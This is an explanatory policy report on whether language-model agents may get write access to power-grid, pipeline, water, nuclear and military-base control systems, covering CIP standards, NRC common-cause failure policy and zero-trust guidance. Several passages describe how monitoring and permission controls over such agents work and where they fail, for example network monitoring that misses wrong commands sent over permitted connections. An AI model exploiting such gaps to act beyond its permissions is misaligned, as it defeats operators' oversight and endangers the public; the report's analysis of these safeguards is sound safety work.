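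Running the agent locally removes most of the problems with evidence but does not improve its decisions. A local agent could pass a CIP audit and still open the wrong breaker once in every 50 commands, because the audit covers the security of the system that sends the commands, not whether the commands are correct.

Other NERC standards cover how utilities operate the grid. One requires them to staff control rooms with certified operators. An agent cannot hold a certificate, but automatic generation control (AGC) already sends commands to power stations without a certificate, so the requirement doesn't settle whether an agent may send them. If an agent overloaded a line, the utility could face a penalty. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) treats as an open question whether an AI-driven decision would lead to the same enforcement as a human one.

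A newer standard, CIP-015-1, would help a utility supervise a local agent. FERC approved it in June 2025, and it requires utilities to monitor network traffic inside the perimeter. Such monitoring could reveal an agent contacting a relay it has no reason to reach, but not a wrong command sent over a permitted connection. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) listed a successor, CIP-015-2, for adoption in June.

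### What changed in 2026

In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, published in January, NERC (2026) concluded that most of the OT used to run the grid now lies outside the high and medium impact ratings. NERC also noted that control data often crosses public telecommunications networks unencrypted. It recommended wider use of multi-factor authentication and high priority for its own work on cloud services. For the roadmap, NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks. Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, presented a ranking in July in which the compromise of cloud systems came 8th and attacks on AI tools came 18th. The AI category concerns attackers who target AI, so the ranking doesn't show how worried utilities are about an agent's own mistakes.

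In Order No. 919, one of three orders affecting CIP that it issued on 19 March, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that accommodate virtualization, in which one physical server runs several software-based computers called virtual machines. Because virtual machines can move between servers, the revised CIP-010 no longer relies only on a fixed baseline configuration. This could make it easier for a utility to run a local agent on shared hardware. Under the order, the standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, but utilities can adopt them from late November 2026. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment, asked FERC to address cloud deployment as well, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding's scope.

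The order also changes how utilities handle equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Until now they have had to apply for an exception. Under the new standards, a utility can decide for itself that a system lacks the capability and protect it in another way. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, and a utility might describe a hosted language model the same way. FERC was concerned about self-granted exceptions in general and ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each use, and send FERC an anonymised summary every year without publishing individual utilities' data. The exception applies only to requirements that contain the phrase "per system capability", so it would not excuse an agent from CIP as a whole.

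In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low impact systems. Utilities will have to authenticate remote users and protect their login information, because an attacker could do serious damage by compromising many small sites at once. An agent connected to hundreds of small sites poses a similar risk even without an attacker. CIP-003-11 would make the agent's connections more secure but would not limit how many sites it could switch off. The third order, summarized by FERC (2026), approved a new definition of "control center".

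NERC's cloud project has moved more slowly. WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026) says the drafters spent much of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, then gave up because too much would have to change. They decided to write a parallel set, the CIP-100 series, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as more flexible. NERC collected informal comments on the first drafts from 8 July to 21 August. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's guide, forecast ballots for later in the year.

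The new series would still cover the agent in the control centre. Alrich writes in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the drafts keep the 15-minute test. He doubts the standards will take effect before 2030, partly because the drafts rely on undefined terms such as "cyber service".

In its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC told the US Department of Energy that AI might help control voltage and could adjust the settings of protective relays as conditions change. NERC included these uses in a preliminary list of possible benefits and proposed no rules for giving an agent access to these controls.

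The most direct regulatory steps on AI in 2026 have so far been state efforts to collect information. Mondaq reports that Arizona's utility regulator asked electric, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. On 17 September, New York's regulator ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), the first reports are due within 60 days, and the regulator will use them to decide what rules it needs. If the reports distinguish agents that advise from agents that can send commands, they could provide the first public count of agents with write access.

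### Pipelines

In May 2021 a ransomware attack on the office systems of Colonial Pipeline led the company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, responded with mandatory security directives. It has since revised and renewed them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

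TSA's directives apply to operators it designates as critical. Each operator needs a TSA-approved plan that separates the control network from the office network, restricts access, monitors for intrusions and keeps software patched. The plan has to cover any system whose compromise could disrupt operations, even if the disruption would take more than 15 minutes to begin. An agent that schedules next week's fuel deliveries could therefore fall under the directives, while a comparable agent at a power company would fall outside CIP.

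The directives would not forbid a pipeline company from using a cloud-hosted agent to start pumps, but the company would have to explain in its plan how it protects the connection and how the pipeline would keep running if the cloud service were compromised. This gives the company more flexibility than CIP's detailed evidence requirements do, but TSA still has to approve the plan.

A different agency, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, regulates pipeline control rooms. Its rules define a controller as a qualified individual who remotely monitors and controls the pipeline and is accountable for doing so. An agent could not hold that position, but the rules do not require the controller to issue every command by hand.

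Several of the control-room rules would help limit an agent's mistakes. Companies have to limit controllers' working hours, check alarm settings every year and monitor whether each controller has too much to do. When they move field equipment or change the SCADA displays in ways that affect safety, they must check that each reading on the screen matches the equipment it represents. A check like this would have caught the swapped labels in the example of the four water tanks. If an agent's requests for approval overloaded a controller, the duty to monitor workload would give the company a reason to reduce them. These rules apply to gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines, not water mains.

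### Water

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 sets the main federal cybersecurity duty for drinking-water utilities. Utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including their electronic controls, and prepare an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have reviewed the assessment. The law does not set minimum security controls, and about four in five community water systems are too small for it to apply.

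In March 2023, EPA tried to go further by telling states to examine cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from two water-industry associations. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement that July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

A utility could therefore connect a cloud-hosted agent to the pumping station described at the start of this report without vetting the provider's staff, defining a perimeter or keeping the model on a fixed version. A larger utility should include the agent in its next risk assessment, but that might be several years away. Some states add their own requirements.

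Federal rules are stricter about water quality. For example, when a plant treats river or lake water, the disinfectant in the water entering the mains may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. This applies whether a person, a PLC or an agent sets the dose, so an agent that keeps the level too low for too long puts the utility in violation. But the rule covers only the result after the agent has acted, and no comparable limit would stop the agent from closing a valve too fast and bursting a main.

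### Whether CIP slows agents usefully

Supporters of CIP can argue that a utility should be able to produce the evidence CIP requires before any software switches transmission lines. A utility that doesn't know which version of a model it is running, or who can alter it, can't rely on earlier tests. Utilities can still use agents legally, since an agent on local servers can meet the rules. The rules slow down hosted agents the most, and those are the ones a provider can change without telling the utility.

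The argument is weaker for the agent's decisions. A delay makes the grid safer only if utilities use the time to measure how often agents make mistakes, and CIP does not require that. Strict rules can also delay useful tools. A utility might keep a good alarm-sorting agent out of its control room because it isn't sure whether the 15-minute test applies.

Critics can add that the rules push agents into systems with fewer protections. NERC's finding that most OT already lies outside the high and medium ratings makes this plausible. Suppose a company manages 49 solar farms of 30 megawatts each from one control centre. A centre that controls generation becomes medium impact at 1,500 megawatts in one interconnected grid, so this one, at 1,470 megawatts, can be low impact and may use cloud services. Two more farms would make it medium impact. A cloud-hosted agent that could disconnect all 49 farms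 at once would face few of the obstacles described above, even though the loss would be about four times the 355-megawatt disconnection near Granada before the Iberian blackout.

There is little evidence that CIP has caused such a shift. Energy Central's article on the cloud reports that the small amount of OT now in the cloud includes systems outside CIP's scope. The rules may have pushed cloud projects toward those systems, or utilities may have started with their least critical equipment. Water companies face no CIP requirements, so CIP can't explain any use of agents there.

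Relaxing the rules for control centres would do little to reduce the risk at smaller sites. Regulators could address that risk more directly by counting the total generation or demand that one agent can switch, across every site it can reach, and applying stricter rules above a threshold. CIP already does something similar for control centres, and FERC's auditors tell companies to include small generators in the total. But a count for each agent would still miss a fault that many agents share. If 30 companies each used the same model to manage 1,000 megawatts, each would be below the threshold, but a single bad update could affect 30,000 megawatts.

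## What nuclear regulators' caution about digital controls shows

Many copies of one language model can share a fault, and nuclear regulators have already faced a closely similar problem. A reactor's protection system stops the chain reaction and starts emergency cooling when a measurement passes a limit. When plants began replacing the analogue electronics in these systems with computers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider what would happen if every computer ran the same faulty program. Opponents of write access can cite the NRC's policy on this, which is more than 30 years old, as a reason to keep language models away from controls.

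### Four channels and one shared fault

Suppose a protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and any one of them can shut the reactor down. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. Many real systems require two channels to agree. Such a system fails if three channels fail, which happens about four times in a billion demands.

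Now suppose that all four computers run the same program, and that it contains a mistake that defeats all of them once in 10,000 demands. With any one channel still enough to shut the reactor down, the chance of failure becomes

$$P \approx 0.001^4 + 0.0001 \approx 0.0001$$

The system is 100 million times more likely to fail than originally calculated. A fifth channel with the same program would not help, but a backup that works differently would. If the backup fails once in 100 demands for unrelated reasons, both systems fail together about once in a million demands.

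Engineers call a fault shared by every copy a common-cause failure, and the use of different designs diversity. Worn parts usually fail at different times, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the day it is installed, and one unusual event can trigger it in all of them. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance NRC staff use to review such systems, says most digital systems "cannot be fully tested" because they can fail in too many ways. A hidden mistake can also start emergency equipment when nothing is wrong.

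### From a required backup to a risk calculation

The concern is older than digital protection. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures that could affect several safety devices at once. The NRC adopted its policy for digital systems in July 1993. A company that wanted to install one had to:

- assess whether the plant had enough diversity and defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection;
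- analyse what a shared software failure would do in each accident covered by the plant's safety report;
- provide a different means of protection if that failure could disable a safety function;
- give operators displays and controls in the main control room that did not depend on the digital system.

The policy required the company to provide a backup if a shared failure could disable an important safety function, even if the risk was tiny. But the company could use realistic assumptions in its analysis instead of the worst case, and the backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment.

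In the staff paper *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076), Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let companies use risk calculations to justify having no automatic backup. The revised policy the commissioners approved in May 2023 requires a backup only if the shared failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and the company cannot show that other measures are adequate. On control-room displays, the commissioners went further than the staff had proposed. The final text, which Veil (2023) sent to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, lets a company propose another approach if the plant is equally safe.

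Even after the change, the NRC could not calculate how often software fails. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of shared digital failures. The staff would therefore not accept an argument that careful design had made such a failure rare in the most important systems. Companies would instead have to assume a pessimistic probability and show that the plant's risk was still acceptable.

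Suppose a plant needs a safety function once in 1,000 years, and a separate system would handle 99 of every 100 such events. Even if the new software failed every time, harm would occur only once in 100,000 years. If that is acceptable, nobody needs to know the software's failure rate. A factory could test an agent's permissions the same way, by assuming that the agent always chooses the worst setting its limits allow.

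### Limerick

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania has two reactors, which entered service in 1986 and 1990. In October 2021 Westinghouse (2021) announced a contract to replace several of the plant's analogue safety systems with one digital system. The plant's owner, Constellation, applied for approval on 26 September 2022, and the NRC granted it on 2 January 2026. NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating American plant authorized to make such a replacement.

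NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) explains the decision. The new system has four channels, and an analysis of equipment failures, which did not cover software, found that no single failure could disable more than one of them. Constellation therefore simulated the accidents in the plant's safety report again, assuming that the entire software platform had failed and that none of its automatic protection worked.

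The plant could still cope because a backup on a different software platform can start the emergency equipment, and operators can shut the reactor down with hard-wired buttons. In accidents that require operators to act, they have at least ten minutes. Constellation also analysed ten cases in which the software started or isolated equipment by mistake.

However, the main system and the backup both send their commands to pumps and valves through the same type of interface module, so a fault in every module would block both systems. Constellation argued that testing had ruled out such a fault, because simulations in 2015 had covered every logic branch and simulations in 2025 had covered every combination of inputs. NRC staff found that the simulations had left out some inputs and that the module was too complex to count as a simple device. They concluded that testing had made a shared fault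 much less likely but had not ruled it out. They approved the design partly because the system would alert operators to failed modules and operators could act by other means, in some cases from outside the control room.

The NRC approved Limerick's software even though it might contain a hidden fault, because the plant could withstand one. The approval is a more useful precedent for agents than a ban would be, although language models, unlike this software, don't follow fixed rules.

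### What regulators say about AI

The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes four levels of AI and autonomy. At the insight level, AI assists with work that doesn't affect the plant's safety or control. At collaboration, it makes recommendations that a person checks and carries out. At operation, it makes decisions and acts under human oversight, and at full autonomy it does so without relying on people. The levels describe how closely people are involved and do not distinguish an agent that adjusts a setpoint from one that rewrites a safety function.

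In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications, which the NRC describes as a set of guiding principles. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC data scientist said in February 2025 that a review had found existing regulations flexible enough for many uses of AI. The agency was still considering more precise requirements.

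Some of the gaps are in guidance that assumes people run the plant. Nuclear Engineering International lists guidance on manual actions and periodic tests as examples. Another example is guidance on keeping control-room air breathable, which might have to focus on protecting equipment instead if nobody worked there.

Attitudes to AI in nuclear power have changed faster than the technical evidence has developed. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) recalls that nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence three years earlier, and writes that even regulators now embrace the technology. But a project by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency found that AI was still difficult to justify for real-time monitoring. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, an AI system's ability to explain its output was not enough for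 uses with higher safety consequences.

Much of the nuclear industry's use of language models is office work. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI, not reactor controls. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society reported that the Department of Energy had used an AI tool to generate a chapter of a licence application. The tool cannot control a reactor, but a mistake in the chapter could mislead a reviewer.

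*Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, criticizes the NRC for having no AI-specific rules and says that four American reactors already use AI in live operations. "Operations" can include software that only monitors equipment, so the count is not evidence that a language model controls a reactor. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, a 2026 study of small reactors, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues used language-model agents to look for security weaknesses in a simulated plant and kept the agents separate from real equipment.

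Some reactor developers do plan for much more autonomy. Microreactors are small enough to transport by truck, and their developers hope to run them with few staff on site. Westinghouse describes its eVinci design as capable of near-autonomous operation, which does not require a language model. Westinghouse's Advanced Logic System, which it has promoted for eVinci, uses chips with fixed logic, and Limerick's interface modules are based on the same technology. Many microreactor designs also rely on the chain reaction slowing as the fuel heats up. A reactor described as autonomous therefore may or may not use software to make difficult decisions.

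### Which parts of the precedent apply to agents

Rare software failures are even harder to quantify for language models. Constellation could at least try to test every combination of inputs to a chip, but nobody can do that for a model that accepts any text. But the NRC's problem was with rare failures, and a plant can still measure an agent's routine errors.

Copies of one model also share faults, so having them vote helps less than it appears to. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in 2 per cent of cases. If three copies erred independently, at least two would be wrong in only 0.12 per cent of cases. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that all three copies share, voting can't correct those errors, and the majority will be wrong in about 1 per cent of cases.

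Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but they are trained on much of the same text, and a faulty sensor would give them all bad data. The NRC requires documented reasons why a backup is unlikely to have the same fault. Such reasons would be easy to give for a hard-wired button but hard to give for a second language model. Even for conventional systems, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that countries have not agreed on how much diversity is enough.

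The severity of the hazard is a weaker basis for comparison. A reactor accident can contaminate a large area, which makes it far more serious than a wrong temperature in an office. Even within a nuclear plant, the NRC expects a more rigorous analysis of the system that shuts down the reactor than of a chiller that cools the control room, since operators have other ways to deal with heat there. For the least important systems, a company can skip the detailed analysis if it shows that a failure could not cause serious harm.

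The precedent therefore suggests looking at what each agent can reach, and doesn't justify keeping agents away from every pump and thermostat. Under the NRC's guidance, reviewers should assess connected systems by the standard for the most important one. By that rule, an agent that adjusts office heating but can also reach a refinery's safety system needs as much scrutiny as the safety system.

The NRC can also demand proof before it lets a plant install anything of this kind. Constellation had to supplement its application with 30 letters. No federal regulator has that power over a water company that wants to connect an agent to its pumps, so the company would have to demand the evidence itself. A refusal also matters less if another authority can approve the project. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the Energy and Defense departments a larger role in reactor licensing. E&E News' *Nuclear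 regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* reports that NRC staff may observe those departments' reviews, ask questions and comment. Supporters of the change note that both departments have long regulated their own reactors.

### The cost of slow approval

Critics of the NRC's approach argue that caution also creates safety risks, because plants keep old equipment while they wait. Zhang, Bao and colleagues write in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that digital upgrades would greatly benefit existing reactors, but that shared software failures remain an obstacle to approval. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022) list the time-consuming licensing process among the barriers to upgrading in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. In January 2026 the NRC acknowledged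 that much of the American fleet still relied on analogue controls.

The delay matters because new equipment can reveal faults that old equipment does not. The NRC allowed Limerick to drop some periodic tests since the plant's digital system checks itself continuously.

Diversity can also make a plant more complicated, because a second system needs its own maintenance and can act when it shouldn't. EPRI argues that the usual focus on diversity leaves out design measures that may protect better and add less complexity. The 2023 policy partly reflects this view, because it lets companies rely on such measures if they can show those measures are adequate.

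None of these sources measures how much risk the delay has added, and the NRC was not the only cause of the delay. Limerick's review took 39 months, but Constellation had to replace its application after mistakenly including confidential information in the public version. The review also had benefits. The tests of every input combination were done in 2025, while the NRC was examining the interface modules, and NRC staff found gaps in the claim that testing had ruled out a shared fault.

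One could similarly argue that every month of caution about agents leaves tired operators and unread alarms in place. That is a fair reason to test agents that advise operators, but a weaker reason to give agents write access, because the critics of nuclear regulators' caution want to replace ageing electronics with digital controls that do the same job and report their own faults. A water company with a 30-year-old relay panel can get most of that benefit from an ordinary PLC.

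## Control systems on military bases

A large military base needs most of the services of a small town, including electricity, drinking water, heating, fuel and fire protection. The US armed forces call the computers that run these services facility-related control systems (FRCS), a term that also covers alarms and electronic door locks. The equipment resembles civilian equipment, but a fault in a heating or cooling system can stop military work in another building.

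### From a chiller to an operations centre

Suppose one set of chillers sends cold water to an office block and a nearby data hall. An agent has permission to start and stop the chillers and an instruction to save electricity.

1. On a Saturday the agent finds the offices empty and stops the chillers. Its records don't show that the same pipes cool the data hall.
2. The data hall's pumps and fans keep running, but the water gets warmer.
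3. The servers overheat and shut themselves down.
4. The operations centre across the base still has power and staff, but its screens go blank because their data came from those servers.

The time between the first and third steps depends mostly on how much cold water is in the system:

$$t = \frac{V \cdot c \cdot \Delta T}{P}$$

*V* is the volume of water, *c* is 4.2 megajoules per cubic metre per degree, ΔT is how far the water can warm before the servers overheat, and *P* is the heat from the servers. With 20 cubic metres, 6 degrees and half a megawatt, the staff have about 17 minutes to restore cooling. A technician who has to drive in may not arrive in time, and many large chillers block a restart for several minutes to protect the compressor. A backup generator would not help, because the power never failed.

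### Utilities on both sides of the fence

Bases depend heavily on civilian utilities. Most buy their electricity from the commercial grid and keep generators that can power important buildings until the fuel runs out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, visited or contacted 20 installations for a review of utility disruptions. GAO chose them partly because some had suffered repeated disruptions or had lost more than one kind of utility.

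A base's civilian power or water supplier may face weaker rules than the base does. The CIP standards exclude many local power lines, and water companies have no equivalent federal standards. A base could vet its own agents strictly and still lose its water because of an agent at the local waterworks.

Some bases have also sold their pipes and wires to private companies, which run them under contracts that can last 50 years. The company then owns the controllers, even those inside the fence. The main Pentagon guidance on this subject is *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, from the chief information officer of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). It covers only systems that the department owns, up to the point where they connect to someone else's. The base would probably need to rely on its contract with the company to restrict an agent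 at a privatised substation.

### Design and authorisation

Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-06 is the Department of Defense's standard for designing secure control systems in buildings. According to WBDG, an online library of building standards, it applies to every facility-related control system that includes a network and gives specific guidance for systems whose failure would have a low or moderate impact. The October 2023 edition, *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)*, is now stamped "cancelled", so a contractor has to check which edition applies. Because the standard deals only with design, it would cover an agent in the plans for a new chiller plant, but probably not one that a vendor added to an existing plant in a software update.

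A system that meets the design standard still needs an authority to operate before anyone can switch it on. A senior official grants this after accepting the risk, usually under a process called the Risk Management Framework. The system's owner rates the harm that a failure could cause and chooses security controls to match. Assessors test the controls, the official decides, and the owner then keeps monitoring the system. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of Pentagon programmes that fund environmental and energy technology, requires teams working on FRCS to show that their system, components and devices can obtain this authorisation. The Pentagon announced a replacement for the framework in September 2025, but its zero-trust guidance two months later still referred to the old one.

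For an agent with write access, the owner would have to rate the worst command the agent could send. A language model in a commercial cloud would probably need its own authorisation. Most of the authorisation process concerns security, as with the CIP standards, so an authorised agent could still stop the wrong chiller.

### What zero trust would require of an agent

Under a zero-trust approach, software checks the identity and permissions of every person and device, even those already inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder may be among them. A July 2025 directive required the armed services to apply this approach to control systems as well as office computers. The guidance that followed in November lists 105 activities, and MeriTalk reports that 84 of them form the minimum "target" level.

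The guidance uses the term "non-person entity" for anything with a digital identity that acts on a network but isn't human, including autonomous applications and automated bots. An agent fits that definition, so the base would have to list it in an inventory, give it a digital certificate where the equipment allows, monitor its behaviour and block any unauthorised access.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide published in April with the Pentagon and three other departments and agencies, is advisory and does not mention AI agents. Its recommendations are more specific about controllers. Neither document uses the ladder of access, but their provisions fit it roughly as follows:

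| What the agent may do | November 2025 guidance | April 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Inventory, certificate, no access by default | Push data out and keep inbound connections to a minimum |
| Change a setpoint | The same | Write permission for individual data points in the PLC |
| Issue a command | The same | Privileged access only when needed, and for a limited time |
| Change control logic | Only "authorized individuals" may alter the files | Multi-factor authentication, formal review, full backup before and after |
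| Change a safety system | The same as for control logic | Keep safety systems separate from control systems |

In the chiller example, permissions for individual data points would have allowed the base to let the agent change office temperatures but not stop the chillers. Time limits on access are less suitable, because an agent that adjusts a building every 15 minutes needs access all day. Multi-factor authentication can keep a person involved in changes to control logic, because CISA notes that a common second factor in these systems is physical access, which a software agent cannot provide.

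The November guidance also requires human approval for changes to how the network is divided, and a human in the loop when software responds automatically to a security incident. Neither provision covers setpoints, so if a base authorises an agent to set the chilled-water temperature, neither requires a person to approve each change.

The guidance also excludes "defense critical infrastructure", meaning assets whose loss would cripple the military's ability to do its job. The Pentagon plans separate guidance for those. If the data hall's commander counts the chillers as part of that infrastructure, the November guidance no longer covers them, although other security rules still do.

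The deadlines are also some years away. Slides by Resnick (2025), from the Pentagon's zero-trust office, give notional dates of fiscal year 2030 for control systems to reach the target level and 2033 for the advanced level. A vendor could offer a base an agent well before then.

### What the audits found

Zero trust starts with an inventory of equipment, which the armed services have struggled to produce. In 2017 or early 2018, the Pentagon told Congress that most of the services had not completed an inventory of their facility-related control systems (FRCS). Federal News Network reported that they lacked the tools and expertise to do so. Roll Call's *US military bases lack digital security oversight, audit finds* (2019) describes a GAO finding that most service branches did not monitor whether or how more than 100 installations used electronic access systems for their buildings.

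According to documents that GAO found, quoted in Military Times (2015), "most" Navy and Marine Corps industrial control systems had very little security. In December 2016, Congress ordered a search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Joint Staff picked 64 priority installations, 28 belonging to the Air Force, 24 to the Army and 12 to the Navy.

The Navy assessed 14 installations between July 2020 and November 2023, including six that were not on the original list but were added because of pandemic travel limits. In February 2025, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* found that the Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing the weaknesses it had identified. The public version omits the number of weaknesses. One Navy official told the auditors that the Navy thought it had to identify weaknesses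 but not fix them. Two Navy commands and the system owners did not always know or agree on which organisation owned each control system, and even when they did, they could not always agree on who should pay. The Navy began tracking the repairs centrally in March 2024, during the audit.

A second audit, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), followed on 13 May 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force had made progress but that all five audited installations lacked staff with enough cybersecurity expertise. Most owners of control systems had not heard about weaknesses they could have fixed. The Air Force agreed to act on all the recommendations.

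Disputed ownership is a particular problem for agents. A base's offices, data hall and chillers could belong to three organisations. One might approve the agent without consulting the others, and during a fault staff might not know who has the authority to disconnect it.

An agent could help with the inventory by comparing drawings, purchase records and recorded network traffic. But CISA warns that active scanning, in which software messages each device to see which ones respond, can knock old equipment offline. An agent with no write access could stop a controller just by scanning the network. The agent should instead use traffic that other software has already recorded.

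### What the armed forces have tried

The best-known digital twin of a base is that of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which Hurricane Michael wrecked in October 2018. Planners used this virtual model during the rebuilding, for example to see how a storm surge would affect a proposed site. A twin used this way is on the first two rungs, because it supplies information and supports recommendations.

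Base microgrids are on the third and fourth rungs, but they use conventional automatic control. Marine Corps Air Station Miramar in San Diego can run important facilities on its own generators, solar panels and landfill gas when the main grid fails. When a base separates from the grid, or "islands", its controller has to balance supply and demand almost at once, which is too fast for a language model. If the base was using 12 megawatts and can generate 7, the controller has to disconnect 5 megawatts of demand, following a list of priorities that engineers drew up in advance.

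Machine-learned control of heating and cooling would normally be on the third rung, because the software adjusts setpoints within limits. Experiments in civilian buildings suggest that this can save energy, but a base has to check which buildings share equipment before using the same method.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models for office work. GenAI.mil is not a control system, but if an engineer gives an assistant control of a laptop that can reach the base's controllers, the assistant could reach them too. The November guidance allows only government equipment with approved software to connect. An approved assistant on a government laptop could meet that rule.

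None of the audits or guidance described here documents a language-model agent with write access to a base's control systems. This is only weak evidence that no base has one, because the audits looked for security weaknesses, not uses of AI, and their public versions omit many technical details.

### Whether a base should let AI manage its utilities

Staff shortages are the most practical argument for AI management. According to Legis1's summary of a GAO report on the upkeep of military buildings, the Pentagon has more than 736,000 facilities, a $285 billion maintenance backlog, too few maintenance workers and unreliable tracking of work orders. An agent could read thousands of work orders and alarms and pick out the chiller most likely to fail next. But the unreliable records would make its advice less reliable too, and someone would still have to replace the compressor. An agent with write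 access would also need people to set its limits and review its logs, and the Air Force installations were already short of that expertise.

Supporters can also point to a base that is cut off from the grid during an attack. Once the microgrid is stable, the remaining decisions are slow and complicated. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a base with 300,000 litres of fuel could supply 7 megawatts for about six and a half days or 4 megawatts for about eleven and a half. An agent could work out which buildings to turn off, which ones share a chiller and when to deliver fuel. The staff would have time to check its plan, so the agent would not need write access.

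A base is also most likely to lose access to a cloud-hosted agent during an attack. The November guidance requires bases to be able to disconnect their control systems from office networks during an incident, and CISA advises designing each part of the control network to run without outside connections. To use an agent in a crisis, a base therefore needs to run the model on its own computers, with backup power and cooling. If the model runs in the data hall from the earlier example, the agent could overheat its own servers by stopping the chillers.

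Old equipment makes the safeguards harder to build. HPAC Engineering's *Cybersecurity* gives a replacement cycle of 10 to 20 years for facility-related control systems (FRCS), compared with 3 to 7 years for office technology. A gateway can check commands for controllers that lack this ability, but only if it is the sole route to them, and that is difficult to confirm without a complete inventory.

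The most serious objection to wide use is that the Pentagon could end up running the same model on many bases. The November guidance calls for separating the networks of different bases so that an intruder cannot move from one to another, but this does not stop identical copies of a model from making the same mistake. If a faulty update reached all 64 priority installations on the same night, each could lose its cooling even though their networks are separate.

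Staggered updates would reduce that risk. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once every 200 days at each base. A 30-day trial would have a 14 per cent chance of revealing it at one base and a 78 per cent chance at ten. But if the fault appears only when a base is running as an island, an ordinary trial would probably miss it, however many bases took part.

The evidence supports letting a locally hosted agent advise staff, and perhaps letting it adjust temperatures in buildings that share no equipment with anything critical. The armed forces already cut bases off from commercial power in exercises to find out what fails. Before giving an agent any control over a base's utilities, they could switch it off during one of these exercises to see whether the staff can still run the base.
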